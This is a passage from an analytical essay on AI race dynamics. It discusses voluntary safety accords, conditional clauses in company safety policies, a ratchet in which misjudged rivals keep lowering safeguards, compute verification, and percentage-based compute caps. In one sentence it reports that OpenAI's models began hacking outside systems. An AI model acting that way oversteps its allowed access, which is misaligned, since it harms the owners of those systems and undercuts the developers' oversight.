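No signer seems to have argued publicly that the Accord would make it fall behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of slower development among the signers, called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was happier with it and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

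Companies may not have complained because they don't mind limits that also bind their main rivals. But the Accord is voluntary and vague, so even a company that expected a real limit to hurt it would have had little reason to object. A binding rule with the same signers would be a better test.

Because nobody can enforce the Accord, each company has to trust the others to carry out their audits seriously. On the day the companies signed it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rival that reads such reports may conclude that it is the only one taking the Accord seriously.

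President Macron of France promoted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, The Next Web reported. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no common limits on risk.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. So OpenAI and Anthropic made a promise that two of their main American rivals did not. A demanding promise would have constrained them more than those rivals, but this one is probably too weak to affect anyone's position. OpenAI's signature, for example, is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a strict limit if Google did not.

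Campaigners want much more than either document offers. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new movement called Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have made their safety promises conditional on what their competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause at the time.

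Such a clause binds only the company that writes it, and protects that company from being the only careful competitor. It might also make strict promises easier to accept, because a company that fears being undercut knows it can get out of them. But it makes the company's safety depend on how well it judges its rivals.

Suppose two developers start with equally strong safeguards, scored at 100, and each matches whatever it thinks the other is doing. Each sees its own safeguards in detail but only part of its rival's, so it underestimates the rival's by 10%. The first developer thinks the second is at 90 and lowers its own safeguards to 90. The second sees this as 81 and lowers its own to 81. After one more round they are at about 73 and 66, although each only wanted to match the other.

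Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. In their model, the teams do this because they want to win, but misjudgment can produce the same ratchet even among teams that only want to avoid being the most careful.

OpenAI's promise to confirm the change first should help if the company checks thoroughly. Announcing an adjustment also gives the rival a chance to show that its safeguards were better than OpenAI thought. Developers could reduce the danger further by letting an outside body decide whether a rival has lowered its standards. They could also promise to raise their safeguards when rivals raise theirs.

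### Checking compliance without revealing strength

Shared measurement is an obvious remedy for misjudged positions. If the American and Chinese governments accepted the same tests, neither could easily believe it was far ahead when it was not. In the bargaining example, this would lower both sides' estimates from 80% towards 50% and make a deal possible.

The best American and Chinese AI models are close in capability, and the race models imply that two governments that learn this might cut corners if they believe a small lead is decisive. Testing released models probably adds little to this danger, since anyone can already compare them. Revealing what each country has in its laboratories could add much more.

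Governments could avoid part of this problem by checking whether a rival obeys an agreement instead of measuring how strong it is. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for joint research. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent during the Cold War by working together on ways to verify nuclear agreements.

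Verification doesn't have to be perfect for a country to accept a deal, but it has to be better the more the country overrates its chance of winning a race. Suppose an even split is worth 50 to a country if its rival keeps the deal and nothing if the rival secretly breaks it. A country that correctly values racing at 30 should accept the deal if it thinks the chance of successful cheating is below 40%. If it instead puts its chance of winning the race at 65%, it will value racing at 45 and accept only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 10%.

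*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that any American government project to build AGI should include a team to develop verification methods, possibly using controls built into AI chips. A separate unit would track rivals' progress and prepare for diplomacy. That unit could correct an exaggerated view of a rival, but an intelligence agency can also create one, as the missile gap showed.

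Outside assessors could do similar work among companies. The auditors that the Accord requires will help most if they use the same standards, because developers cannot compare their results with their rivals' if the tests differ. Auditors could report whether each company kept its promises without publishing how capable its unreleased models are. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may get gentler reports, so rivals would have more reason to trust an assessor that none of them had picked.

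An easier remedy is to ask negotiators to estimate the rival's losses before their own. An American negotiator considering a limit on chips would first list the Chinese projects it would delay, then the American ones. In Cain and colleagues' market-entry experiment, thinking about other people first did not alone change choices, so negotiators should also receive accurate figures on the rival.

A government could also apply the sum-to-100% check by asking one group of analysts to estimate their own country's chance of winning under the proposed limit and a separate group to estimate the rival's. If one of the two must win and the estimates total only 70%, officials should not treat the first group's pessimism as a reason to reject the limit. Nobody seems to have tried this in AI negotiations, but it would cost very little.

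### Cutting everyone by the same percentage

The design of the limit also affects who loses. If one country has 100 units of computing power and another has 20, cutting both by 20% would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Capping both at 20 units would eliminate the lead, so the leading country would have good reason to oppose that cap.

A limit on growth can work the same way. If both countries may at most double their computing power each year, and both do, they will go from 100 and 20 units to 200 and 40 after a year. The ratio will stay the same, but the gap will grow from 80 units to 160.

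Equal percentage cuts may not seem fair to either side. The leader can complain that a 20% cut takes 20 units from it and only four from its rival. The follower can complain that the limit keeps it permanently behind, or that its remaining 16 units are too few to train a frontier model. That last complaint could be correct, so negotiators may need to make an exception for a competitor that would otherwise drop out.

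The countries also need to agree on the starting figures. Estimates of China's computing power range from about 2 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. If China had 2.8 million but declared only 2 million, it could meet a 20% cut by scrapping 400,000. It would still have 2.4 million, whereas an honest cut would leave it with 2.24 million. The United States would be similarly tempted to hide some of its chips. A percentage limit therefore works only if inspectors can count the chips both before and after the cut.

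### When a leader is right to refuse

Some leaders that refuse an agreement have judged their position correctly. Suppose one country really does have an 80% chance of winning the race for a prize of 100. Racing is worth 60 to it, so it should reject an even split worth 50. Bucknall and colleagues likewise note that a leading state may refuse to cooperate on AI safety because the research could improve its rival's capabilities more than its own.

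But a leader that is right to reject an even split can still gain from an uneven one. The rival has a 20% chance of winning and the same cost of 20, so it expects to gain nothing from racing. A split of 70 to 30 would leave both countries better off than racing, so the leader would be mistaken to refuse it.

The leader may also judge its chances correctly but overestimate the prize. If winning is worth only 50, racing is worth 20 to the leader (0.8 × 50 − 20), and even an equal split would give it 25. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz doubts that the United States could soon build AI powerful enough to let it impose its will on China. He points out that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq although it was far stronger than its opponents.

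According to Mateusz, the United States is right to race only if such AI is possible, it is achievable soon, American dominance would be good, and racing is still the best choice after China reacts. Advocates of racing often assume the first three and argue only about the last. A government could therefore measure its lead over China perfectly and still be wrong to refuse a limit.

A larger lead doesn't always make the leader safer. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile rival will not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A very hostile rival may use it sooner, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of research says that a wider gap then makes disaster more likely. An American president who refuses a limit in order to stay well ahead needs to judge how much China fears losing, as well as how far behind it is.
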